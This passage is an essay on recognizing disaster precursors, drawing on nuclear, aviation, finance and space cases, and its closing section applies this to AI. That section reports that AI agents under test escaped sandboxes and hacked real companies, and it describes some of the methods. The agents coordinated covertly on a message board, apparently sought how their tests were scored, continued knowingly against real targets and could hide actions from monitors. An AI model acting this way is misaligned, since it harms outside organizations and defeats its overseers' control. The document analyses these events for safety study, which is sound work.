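Researchers can avoid the effect of hindsight by rating the danger first and then waiting to see what happens. Disasters are so rare that this takes many years or many sites. If each site had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during the study, researchers would need 10,000 sites to expect ten failures. The space shuttle provides a small example. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell recalls that NASA invited her in 1988 to study some of the shuttle's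 subsystems. The head of mission safety and some of the astronauts told her they were worried about the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat on re-entry, so she analysed the risk of an accident from failing tiles. Fifteen years later, Columbia broke up on re-entry after foam had damaged its heat shield. The worry was only partly right, because the foam had struck a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing rather than a tile. The example also does not show how many of the astronauts' other worries came to nothing.

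The other example is the pair of estimates of shuttle risk that Feynman collected in 1986. The shuttle then flew 110 more times, with one loss. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, NASA could expect about one loss in 110 flights, compared with about one in a thousand programmes of that length at the managers' 1 in 100,000. NASA had redesigned the booster joint before those flights, so the engineers had been estimating the risk of a somewhat different vehicle.

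## Can precursors be told from ordinary faults in time?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, rates faults by how close they came to causing an accident. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme covers every commercial reactor, including the great majority that never have an accident, so it avoids the weakness of studies that start from disasters. A review committee urged the NRC to analyse precursors in 1978, and the agency set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004), the main aim was to estimate the combined risk from all operating plants rather than the risk from any one plant.

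### How the NRC scores a fault

Companies that run reactors have to report certain faults to the NRC. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how these reports are assessed. A contractor compares each report, about 100 to 200 a year, with a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system, and screens out about 85 per cent. Analysts study the rest with a computer model of the plant. The model contains the chance that each important part will fail, and the combinations of failures that would lead to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and may melt.

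The analysts use one of two measures, depending on what happened.

- *Conditional core damage probability.* Something upset the plant, such as a loss of outside power. The analysts take the upset and any broken equipment as given, and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would have failed too.
- *Increase in core damage probability.* Equipment was out of order for a time, but nothing happened that required it. The analysts calculate how far the chance of core damage over that time exceeded its usual level.

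Suppose a plant loses outside power and one of its two emergency generators does not start, but the other works. If, to use invented figures, the working generator had a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and the crew then had a 1 in 10 chance of not restoring power in time, the event's score is 0.02 × 0.1, or 2 in 1,000. The NRC gave the same score to a similar event at the Catawba plant in South Carolina in 1996.

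An event counts as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, although the NRC uses a higher threshold for some upsets. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, a score of at least 1 in 10,000 makes it an "important" precursor, and at least 1 in 1,000 makes it a "significant" one, which the agency reports to Congress.

This way of scoring avoids the mistake of NASA's engineers, who took each safe return as support for their analysis. The second generator's success does not lower the score, because the analysts still count its usual chance of failing. The method therefore addresses Vaughan's account most directly. It partly addresses Perrow's too, because analysts look for separate faults that overlapped in time, whereas the NRC's ordinary inspection findings usually rate each of a company's failings separately. But the model can only combine failures in ways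 its builders foresaw, and Perrow was worried about the combinations they missed.

### What the scores show about Three Mile Island

Companies filed 165 reports in 2024, and analysts found ten precursors (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 were the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65 per cent of the total risk. A regulator who only counted faults would have given those two no more attention than any of the other 72.

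The NRC also lists all 57 significant precursors from 1969 to 2002. The scores of the 36 that came before the Three Mile Island accident add up to about 0.96, which is the number of core-damage accidents to expect from them, and one happened. The scores of the 21 later events add up to about 0.11, and no core-damage accident has happened since. The scores therefore look reasonable, but this is a weak test. Two events account for almost three-quarters of the first total. One of them, a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama that an engineer started while looking for air leaks with a candle, has the highest score on the list, 0.4. The NRC accepts that its simpler early calculations may have overestimated some risks, and its analysts scored all 36 earlier events after Three Mile Island.

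Ranking the listed events by score would not have picked out the right warning. The NRC's score for the valve that stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977, the event behind Bert Dunn's memos, is 1 in 1,000, the lowest possible for a significant precursor. Of the 36 events before the accident, 29 have higher scores, so someone working down from the highest score would have reached Dunn's warning near the end.

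The score measures how close one plant came to damage on one day, when the reactor was running at low power and the crew found the open valve. Dunn was worried about what operators at every similar plant would do next time. Scoring works well for identifying dangerous events, but it is a poor way to find the lessons other plants need, and finding those lessons mattered more at Three Mile Island.

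Three Mile Island Unit 2, the reactor that melted, had a significant precursor in April 1978, when some of its steam relief valves stuck open for about four minutes. The NRC put the chance of such an event leading to core damage at 6 in 1,000. Beaver Valley had an event with the same score that year, and Farley and Rancho Seco had higher scores, but none of those three reactors later had a core melt.

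Some faults never get a score because companies do not usually have to report the failure of one of several redundant parts. When analysts search for overlapping faults, they look back through at most a year of a plant's reports. Most of the models still leave out fires inside the plant, so analysts must estimate that risk separately.

### The hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse

The clearest known case of a long build-up that somebody interrupted before the acute phase is the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The top of its reactor vessel is a steel head 18 feet across and 6 inches thick. Tubes for the control rod machinery pass through it. The cooling water inside contains boric acid, which can quickly corrode ordinary steel if it stays wet, and some of the tubes had cracked and were leaking. On 7 March 2002 the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the head.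 Over about 16 square inches, only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding the pressure. The lining was not designed for this, and it had bulged and begun to crack.

FirstEnergy concluded that the tube beside the cavity had probably been leaking for six to eight years. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office, gives a preliminary NRC estimate that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed. It also lists the signs that people at the plant had seen.

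- *Missing water.* Until mid-1998 the plant was losing at most about 0.06 gallons a minute that nobody could account for. The loss then rose to as much as 0.8 gallons. A faulty valve caused most of it, but after FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999 the loss was still 0.15 to 0.25 gallons. The legal limit was 1 gallon.
- *Acid in the air.* Staff had seldom needed to clean the air coolers before 1998. They cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Boric acid also clogged the filters of the radiation monitors hundreds of times.
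- *Rust.* The filters collected particles of iron oxide, which steel produces when it corrodes. NRC inspectors noted this in 1999 and called it a "distraction to plant personnel".
- *Photographs.* In 2000 a FirstEnergy official, by his own account, showed an NRC inspector pictures of rust-coloured acid on the head. The inspector did not remember them, but said he would not have thought them significant.

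Several of the accounts of inaction fit parts of this record. As Turner would expect, the faulty valve was a decoy, and the inspectors did not know what rust on the head could mean. Cleaning the coolers became routine maintenance, an example of normalization. Staff in the NRC's regional office knew some of the signs but did not pass them to specialists who might have understood them, an example of structural secrecy. Downer's account fits poorly, because the NRC had warned the industry about boric acid corrosion in 1988. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer throughout, so it inspected the plant less.

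The precursor programme did not catch the leak. The loss of water was within the limit, so there was apparently no event to report or score. The inspection that found the hole followed a precursor at another plant. In the spring of 2001 inspectors at Oconee in South Carolina found large cracks running around some of the tubes, which could make a tube snap off. The industry and the NRC then ranked the 69 American reactors of this general type by how closely their age and temperature resembled Oconee's. Twelve, including Davis-Besse, already had cracks or were highly likely to have them. In August the NRC asked the owners of these twelve to inspect the tubes by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait.

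This is roughly what the manufacturer had failed to do after 1977. It worked even though the NRC was looking for something else. FirstEnergy's *Root Cause Analysis Report* states that people at the plant knew the tubes might be cracked but had not anticipated the damage to the head. Inspecting a suspect part can reveal a danger that nobody has thought of, a benefit that no calculation made beforehand will include.

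### A six-week delay

FirstEnergy asked to put off the inspection until it stopped the reactor to refuel at the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a mid-February date instead. According to ENR, a construction trade magazine, the agency's inspector general found that its staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern about the cost to the company. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, sharply criticized the inspector general's report. In a finding that the NRC (2003) reproduced in its formal reply, the inspector general accepted that considering the cost fitted the agency's goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on companies, but pointed out that the NRC had asked for inspections by the end of 2001 to protect public health and safety. GAO found that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, and that even this estimate was above the level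 the agency generally accepted.

The delay resembles the overridden warnings of 2008 more than the years of misread rust do. But the staff knew about possible cracks, not the hole, so there is little reason to think they knowingly accepted the actual risk.

The official score took much longer than the inspection. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) appeared almost three years after the discovery and put the increase in the probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000 over the year before it. Most of that figure comes from one sequence of failures:

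1. *The head bursts and leaves a large hole.* The analysts put the chance at 0.03 in the year. It is normally about 5 in a million.
2. *Debris blocks the sump.* After a large leak, the emergency pumps have to reuse water that collects in a sump at the bottom of the building. Loose paint and insulation could have clogged the sump's screen, with a chance of 0.2.
3. *The pumps cannot cope with the blockage.* The chance was 0.8.

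The product is 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.0048, and smaller breaks and other sequences bring the total to about 0.006. Nobody knew about the danger from the sump when the NRC agreed to the delay. FirstEnergy declared the sump unusable in September 2002, while the reactor was already shut, and in October found that debris could also wreck some of the pumps. Both weaknesses dated from the plant's construction. If the sump and pumps had worked as designed, the hole would have scored much lower, though still above 1 in 10,000. Perrow's idea of small faults that combine unseen therefore applies here too, although the hole itself was not small.

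The analysts could not give a proper margin of error. When they varied their assumptions about the sump, the result ranged from a few in 1,000 to several in 100. A score this uncertain can distinguish a serious event from a trivial one, but it can't settle whether to wait six weeks.

Davis-Besse had seven of the 57 significant precursors, more than any other plant. Six of them came between 1977 and 1985, and the NRC may have been right to think that the plant had improved since. But the agency's later rating of the owner did not reflect this history.

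### Reports without blame

The precursor programme depends on legally required reports, but aviation also has a system that depends on people reporting their own mistakes voluntarily. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they were allowed to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same area and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way of warning TWA's.

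The FAA, the aviation regulator, then invited pilots to report their errors, but they were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the task to NASA, which had no power over them. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, whose staff remove the names before storing or sharing the reports. The FAA does not use the reports to punish the senders. It also waives the penalty for someone who broke a rule unintentionally, reported it within ten days and has a clean record for the past five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

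Experienced pilots and controllers read the reports for NASA and send an alert if they think a hazard is urgent, without calculating a probability for each one. The system has gathered more than two million reports, most of them about harmless events that no inspector would have seen. Airliners have still crashed, and nobody can tell how many crashes the system has prevented, partly because airlines acquired better training and equipment over the same years, including the ground-warning devices that the FAA required after the crash in Virginia.

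The system addresses the problem Turner described, because it brings together facts that separate airlines hold. It also lowers the barrier that Pidgeon and O'Leary call blame and organizational politics. They use aviation's systems as their example of how institutions can be designed to learn. The system would have done little for Davis-Besse, where staff did not think of the rust as anybody's mistake and so did not hide it. A regulator can also still choose to ignore a report.

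Voluntary reports cannot show how common a hazard is, since their number depends on people's willingness to submit them. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) describes a study of 36 oil refineries in which the more complex ones spilled hazardous materials more often, as Perrow's theory predicts. But some of the simpler refineries had reported no spills and supplied no injury figures, so they may have been safer or merely worse at keeping records. Cooke argues that an organization should welcome a growing number of reports as long as the incidents become less severe. He offers a model of how this would work but no trial. He also warns that a reporting system will collapse if it receives more incidents than its staff can investigate. Nuclear plants typically write several thousand reports a year about conditions that need attention, and GAO found that inspectors had time to follow up only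 a few of them.

### The credit gap

In finance, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, has looked for a warning sign that does not depend on anyone reporting a problem. Its economists measure the credit owed by households and companies as a share of national income, and call the difference between that share and its long-run trend the credit gap. If credit is 160 per cent of a year's income and the trend is 150 per cent, the gap is 10 percentage points. They calculate the trend for each date from earlier figures only, so that the test does not rely on hindsight.

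Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe (2002), in *Asset Prices, Financial and Monetary Stability*, tested the gap on past crises in 34 countries. With a threshold of 4 points and a horizon of one year, it gave a warning before nearly 80 per cent of the crises and a false alarm about 18 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 4.4, slightly higher than for the neighbours' complaints in the invented waste-tip example. If a country has a banking crisis on average once in 25 years, a warning raises the chance of one from 4 per cent to about 16 per cent, so about five out of six warnings would be false.

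A warning also has to come early enough for banks to raise capital. In *Evaluating Early Warning Indicators of Banking Crises*, Mathias Drehmann and Mikael Juselius (2014) required at least a year and a half's notice. They found that the credit gap was the best single indicator several years ahead, while the share of income that borrowers spend on repaying debt was better shortly before a crisis. Basel III, the international banking rules of 2010, had already made the gap a guide to how much extra capital banks should hold. The extra requirement starts when the gap reaches 2 points and rises to 2.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points, so a gap of 6 points suggests 1.25 per cent.

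Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl (2011), in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time*, compared the American gap as it would have been calculated at the time with the gap calculated later, after new data had changed the estimated trend. The corrections were as large as the gap itself. BIS economists can answer that the early figure is the one that predicted crises in their tests. Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina (2011), in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III*, raised an objection that is harder to answer. When a recession shrinks national income, the ratio of credit to income rises, so following the gap may mean requiring more capital just when banks need relief. National authorities can overrule the guide for this reason, but they can also overrule it for worse reasons.

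The gap can also miss a crisis that begins abroad. Before 2008, German and Swiss banks bought American mortgage securities that later lost much of their value, and domestic credit growth could not reveal this risk.

Of the methods discussed here, the credit gap most directly addresses warnings that people know about and override. Economists can calculate it without any bank admitting to a problem, and publishing it makes it harder for regulators to claim ignorance. It also suits dangers that no single firm is responsible for. But it is a warning about a whole country, and it doesn't show which loans are bad or when a panic will start.

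### The cost of a false alarm

Whether five false warnings out of six are too many depends on what people do in response. In the invented example, about 301 of every 1,000 waste tips have neighbours who complain, and an average of 0.9 of those 301 tips will fail. If a surveyor who checks a tip always finds the fault in time, checking all 301 prevents 0.9 disasters, or one for about every 334 checks. Checking is therefore worthwhile if a disaster costs more than 334 checks, even though about 300 of the 301 checks will find nothing.

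If managers respond to each complaint by closing the tip, and a closure costs as much as 50 checks, preventing one disaster costs as much as about 16,700 checks. Managers may therefore be right not to close a tip because of one complaint, but that does not justify refusing to send a surveyor. They can also check first and close only the tips that fail. If the check finds 90 per cent of the bad tips and wrongly condemns 5 per cent of the sound ones, the managers will carry out 301 checks and close about 16 tips. They will prevent 0.81 disasters at a cost equal to about 1,090 checks, or roughly 1,350 for each disaster prevented.

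A stronger sign, such as movement at the foot of a tip, can justify closing the tip at once. Of about 150 tips with this sign, 50 will fail, so every three closures prevent one disaster on average.

| Sign | Response | Response pays if a disaster costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours complain | Check | 334 checks |
| Neighbours complain | Check, then close if the check finds a fault | about 1,350 checks |
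| Neighbours complain | Close at once | about 16,700 checks |
| The foot moves | Close at once | about 150 checks, or 3 closures |

The decision at Davis-Besse was difficult because the only way to check was to shut the reactor down. A risk of 0.006 spread evenly over a year comes to about 0.0007 over six weeks, or 1 in 1,400. At that risk, the delay was a mistake if core damage would have cost more than 1,400 times what the delay saved. This probably understates the risk, since the hole was growing and the last weeks were more dangerous than the first. FirstEnergy and the public might reasonably disagree about the delay, because the company would pay the whole cost of an early shutdown but only part of the cost of a melted core. At Aberfan, a survey would have taken the Coal Board a few days of an engineer's time, and the village bore nearly all the risk of going without one.

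The table leaves out a second drawback of repeated checks. People who have checked 300 sound tips may be less careful with the next one, so each check that finds nothing may make the next slightly less likely to find a fault. According to the GAO report, the shutdown that followed the discovery cost about $640 million, compared with about $60 million for an ordinary refuelling stop, so FirstEnergy also had a strong financial reason not to find a hole.

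### High-reliability practice and safety imagination

All of these methods depend on people taking warnings seriously. In the late 1980s and 1990s, researchers studied how aircraft carriers and similar organizations did this. In the best-known summary, which Cooke reproduces, Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe name five habits. People in these organizations worry constantly about what could fail, distrust simple explanations, keep a close eye on day-to-day work, prepare to recover from mistakes, and defer to whoever knows most, who makes the decisions in an emergency regardless of rank. On that principle, Boisjoly's objection to launching Challenger in the cold would have outweighed his managers' opinion.

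In 1995, Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm gave an example of how disruptive such habits can be. A seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched for the tool. The next day the officers commended him in a ceremony, which showed the other sailors that they regarded an expensive false alarm as a success.

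The habits are relevant to Turner's and Vaughan's accounts, but the evidence that they prevent disasters is thin. Most of it comes from descriptions of organizations that researchers chose for having few accidents. This is the opposite of the fault in Turner's method but has the same effect, because nobody has counted how many organizations with the same habits had a disaster anyway. Cooke also cites critics who point to friendly-fire deaths as evidence that other parts of the American armed forces are less reliable than the carriers.

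In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view on the American nuclear weapons force, which looked like a high-reliability organization because it had never had an accidental detonation. He found many near misses. According to Cooke, he also gave reasons to doubt that organizations learn well from them. The causes of an incident are usually ambiguous, investigators have interests to protect, people cover up their mistakes, and organizations keep secrets from each other and from parts of themselves. No-fault reporting partly addresses cover-ups and secrecy, and the NRC's use of outside analysts partly addresses investigators' conflicts of interest. None of the methods does much about ambiguity. At Davis-Besse, for example, rust was visible for years, but inspectors thought they already knew its cause.

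Pidgeon and O'Leary propose a habit of mind for this difficulty called safety imagination. People who practise it deliberately fear the worst. They ask "what if" about each hazard, discuss every worst case, set aside their usual way of working, and picture a near miss as the accident it could have become. This directly addresses the reluctance Turner described. It might also help with Downer's accidents, where the theory is wrong, because it does not require prior evidence. At Davis-Besse, it would have meant asking, once the faulty valve was repaired, what else could be producing the acid.

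There is hardly any evidence on whether the habit works. It also produces far more worries than anyone can follow up, so a group that practised it would still need something like the NRC's scores to choose among them, and the score would be a guess for any danger that nobody has modelled.

An outside body can require reports and inspections more easily than imagination. After Davis-Besse, GAO recommended that the NRC develop a way to detect early signs that a plant's approach to safety was deteriorating. The NRC refused, arguing that it would need information about how companies manage their plants, and that collecting it would turn the regulator into a manager.

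## Is AI development in an incubation period?

A period counts as an incubation period only if a disaster follows, so nobody can be certain of living through one. People can still look for signs that one is under way and watch how those in charge respond. They have less evidence about artificial intelligence than about nuclear power, because no regulator scores the faults of AI companies as the NRC scores those of reactors. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

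Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large AI models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success. A model can also work as an agent, carrying out a long task on its own by writing and running programs. Before releasing a model, its developer tests what it can do, including how well it can break into computers.

### Four mechanisms from earlier accidents

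In September 2026 Barkett and colleagues argued that AI companies, however good their intentions, are drifting toward failure as NASA did. They studied Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 2018 and 2019 Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and identified four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weak outside oversight. They hold that all four now operate at once, in companies not much more than a decade old.

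Production pressure comes from competition between the companies and from rivalry between the United States and China. The paper claims that the burden of proof now falls on people who urge caution, as it did on Thiokol's engineers. But three of the four works it cites in support are from 2018 or earlier, and one of them is a mathematical model of a race between developers. Such works can explain why pressure would arise, but they can't show whether it has changed a particular decision.

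False assurance arises when a company tests a model, releases it without catastrophe, and takes this as proof that the model and the tests were sound. NASA drew the same conclusion from its 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger. The evidence of false assurance is better in AI, because models have often scored well on standard tests while behaving in ways those tests were not designed to find.

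The paper's evidence of structural secrecy comes mainly from safety researchers who resigned publicly, several of them from OpenAI. Their accounts deserve attention, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample, so their accounts cannot establish how often managers heard a concern and acted on it.

The authors think weak oversight is the most advanced of the four. AI companies write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether a model has passed. Boeing had a similar arrangement for the 737 MAX, whose software pushed the nose down when a sensor gave false readings. During development, Boeing had expanded the software's authority and let it depend on one sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the FAA, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers. The comparison is fair, although AI companies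 have no equivalent of the FAA delegating the work to them.

Three Mile Island is the least convincing of the three cases. The paper describes years of improvised workarounds that had become standard practice, but the reactor had been in commercial operation for only three months.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their argument. The full record of normalization exists only after a disaster, so they have no "smoking gun". Resignations and rewritten policies are also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. It is often unclear whether odd behaviour in a model is a fault, whereas an engineer can measure a burned O-ring. The paper mentions the events of July 2026 only briefly, although those events are better evidence of structural secrecy than the resignations.

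### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and its technical report from the same day gives the dates. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, in sealed environments without internet access, but they could fetch software from one shared internal service and escaped through it.

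- *May.* During training, agents with tasks they could not complete began leaving notes for each other on the service. By 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour at about that time.
- *27 June.* A monitoring tool reported suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents that were using the service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test need not stop.
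- *4 to 7 July.* The agents' activity put the service out of action. Responders found that agents had taken control of it, closed the security holes they knew of, and let the tests resume.
- *8 to 13 July.* Agents set up a new message board and got out again. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- *19 to 21 July.* A security alert led OpenAI to discover what its agents had done, and it told Hugging Face and the public.

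Two staff members of METR, which tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

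Turner's account fits the early July response very well. The security holes were a familiar kind of problem for the security team, which dealt with them within two days. But they were a decoy, much as tailings were at Aberfan, and drew attention from a greater hazard. Agents stuck on impossible tasks would look for any way to pool their work and get outside, and they found a new way the day after the tests resumed. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it on 27 June. Nobody seems to have hidden it from them, so this is also a clear case of structural secrecy.

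Normalization fits less well. NASA's engineers measured the burns and agreed on limits, whereas OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but did not run it on these tests. In this respect the company was closer to the Coal Board, which never measured the water in its tip. Staff could still have taken the agents' behaviour for a familiar nuisance, because OpenAI already knew that models sometimes cheat to earn a reward and had methods for catching them. In one training run, attempts to probe the environment became more frequent, and some earned rewards.

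There is no sign that the staff on call understood the danger and weighed it against the drawbacks of stopping, although the decision of 27 June might look like an overridden warning. To judge them fairly, we would also need to know how many similar alerts they had rightly dismissed.

Perrow's theory of system accidents explains part of the episode. Every sealed environment depended on the same service, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it, and hundreds of them joined the attack within about a day. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand. Nobody could have predicted those particular flaws, but an escape through the service was foreseeable because agents had already got out that way in May.

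OpenAI says that its current monitoring software would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face, but it improved the software after learning what to look for. The sightings in May and June do not depend on hindsight, but OpenAI is the only source for them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked the outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. They spent six days on its premises. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. A company has little reason to invent warnings that it missed, so the ones OpenAI admits to are probably real, but there may have been others.

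### The breaches in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, the earliest in April, Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organizations. In these tests, which Anthropic ran with an outside company, Irregular, a model has to break into a fictional firm's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies it did, and neither knew.

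The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

- The oldest recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and did not stop.
- Another considered the possibility and reasoned its way back to the belief that everything was a simulation. It published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems.
- The newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real, although it had already broken in.

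Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may behave better, while cautioning that three incidents are not an experiment.

These breaches are a clearer case of unrecognized danger than the one at OpenAI, because no warning reached anyone. Anthropic explains that a test with only fictional targets may appear low-risk, and that belief discouraged people from checking. The breaches would have been easy to miss even with some checking. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one of the six.

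Anthropic classifies the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. This may be right, but it carries the same risk as OpenAI's response in early July. A company can correct a network setting quickly, and it may then pay less attention to the model that continued after identifying its target as real.

### Whether July was the disaster or a precursor

More incidents came to light in the autumn. OpenAI had been reviewing its agents' past activity since July, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Events that contradicted what the companies believed about their tests had therefore accumulated unnoticed for several months, which is what Turner meant by incubation. If the intrusion into Hugging Face was the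 disaster, it was a small one that built up over about two months, but it will have been a precursor if something worse follows.

AI Central's *Profitable Panic* argues that the alarm is excessive, because each incident looks minor on inspection and nobody reports the vast number of times AI systems work properly. For example, one Anthropic model sent a false tip to a website about unsolved murders, but the site's spam filter caught it. The point about unreported successes is sound, and six bad runs in 141,006 is a low rate. But the NRC's analysts would ask how often such a filter fails, and what could have happened if the message had got through.

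### Learning or normalization

Barkett and colleagues suggest a partial test for distinguishing learning from normalization. A company that is learning should change its safety rules in response to new safety information, and mostly tighten them. Under normalization, changes should follow competitors' moves, the wording should become more permissive, and clauses that let a company adjust to its rivals should become entrenched.

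The main changes of 2026 point both ways.

- *February.* Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, dropping a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).
- *July.* Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found evidence of the breaches. It also halted training for a time, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.
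- *August.* OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release next, and held back its largest planned training run.
- *September.* OpenAI paused training again after a research model gained limited internet access. It also shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

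The February change is close to what the normalization account predicts, because it made a safety commitment depend on a rival's position. A reasonable defence is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead, though banks could have made the same argument in 2004 against leaving the mortgage business.

The changes from July to September look more like learning, because each followed a discovery about safety. One of OpenAI's new rules requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as NASA's rules did before the Challenger teleconference.

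There are three reasons not to make too much of this. First, a pause is temporary, whereas a rewritten policy stays in force until somebody changes it, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Second, the companies were under public and legal pressure. The Alabama attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), so the pauses might have been a response to publicity as much as to safety information. Third, OpenAI kept its commercial products running throughout, and AI Central reports that Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI executive, told MIT Technology Review that the company would not "take ourselves far off the frontier".

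The evidence since October is no clearer. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. In effect, it sought evidence of safety before continuing. On 22 October METR and Redwood said that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

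David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that AI companies were not careful enough and that new rules would not suffice without a change of culture. He had a better view of OpenAI's safety work than most people who have left, though he may be more critical of it than those who stayed.

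### Leaders who warn and carry on

In Perrow's account of the financial crisis, people with power knew of a danger and continued anyway. The records of the incidents contain little evidence of this, but the account fits the industry as a whole better. According to The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), the heads of Google's AI division, Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, called for slower progress after the breaches. They evidently believe there is a serious danger, but their companies are still building more capable models.

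Perrow accused financiers of hiding what they knew, but these AI executives are publicly asking for a restraint that would also bind their competitors. They are more like the nine banks that took new capital together in October 2008. Their warnings are evidence of a danger that no single company can remove by stopping. It is unclear how far they would slow down if doing so seriously hurt their own interests.

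### Awareness and release in steps

It is hard to call a hazard unrecognized when the people creating it publish research about it. Barkett and colleagues concede that AI companies know far more about their risks than NASA, the NRC or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They argue that awareness does not prevent normalization while the organization stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. The events of July give their argument some support, because they show that people can know about a hazard in general and miss an instance of it. OpenAI employed people to study models that cheat and escape control, but its staff still did not connect what they saw in May with what happened in July.

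The companies' openness is also mixed evidence. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported an intrusion, so it could hardly have kept this quiet for long. Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence, because the first two organizations it reached had not noticed anything.

Other people expect gradual development to reveal faults while they are still small. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to extract arguments about AI risk from a large set of podcast interviews. In one interview, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that developers can manage the danger through gradual, iterative work, because countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, answers that an existential disaster allows no second chance. The two agree on the current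 state of the technology but disagree about how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures, so more facts about present incidents would do little to settle their dispute.

LeCun can point out that the July intrusion did limited harm and led to many repairs. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known control methods would have prevented it. The essay expresses cautious optimism that better methods can keep pace with more capable agents, provided that companies invest in them. But the model that drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so releasing models in stages, however carefully, would not have caught it, and caution has to begin with the first internal test.

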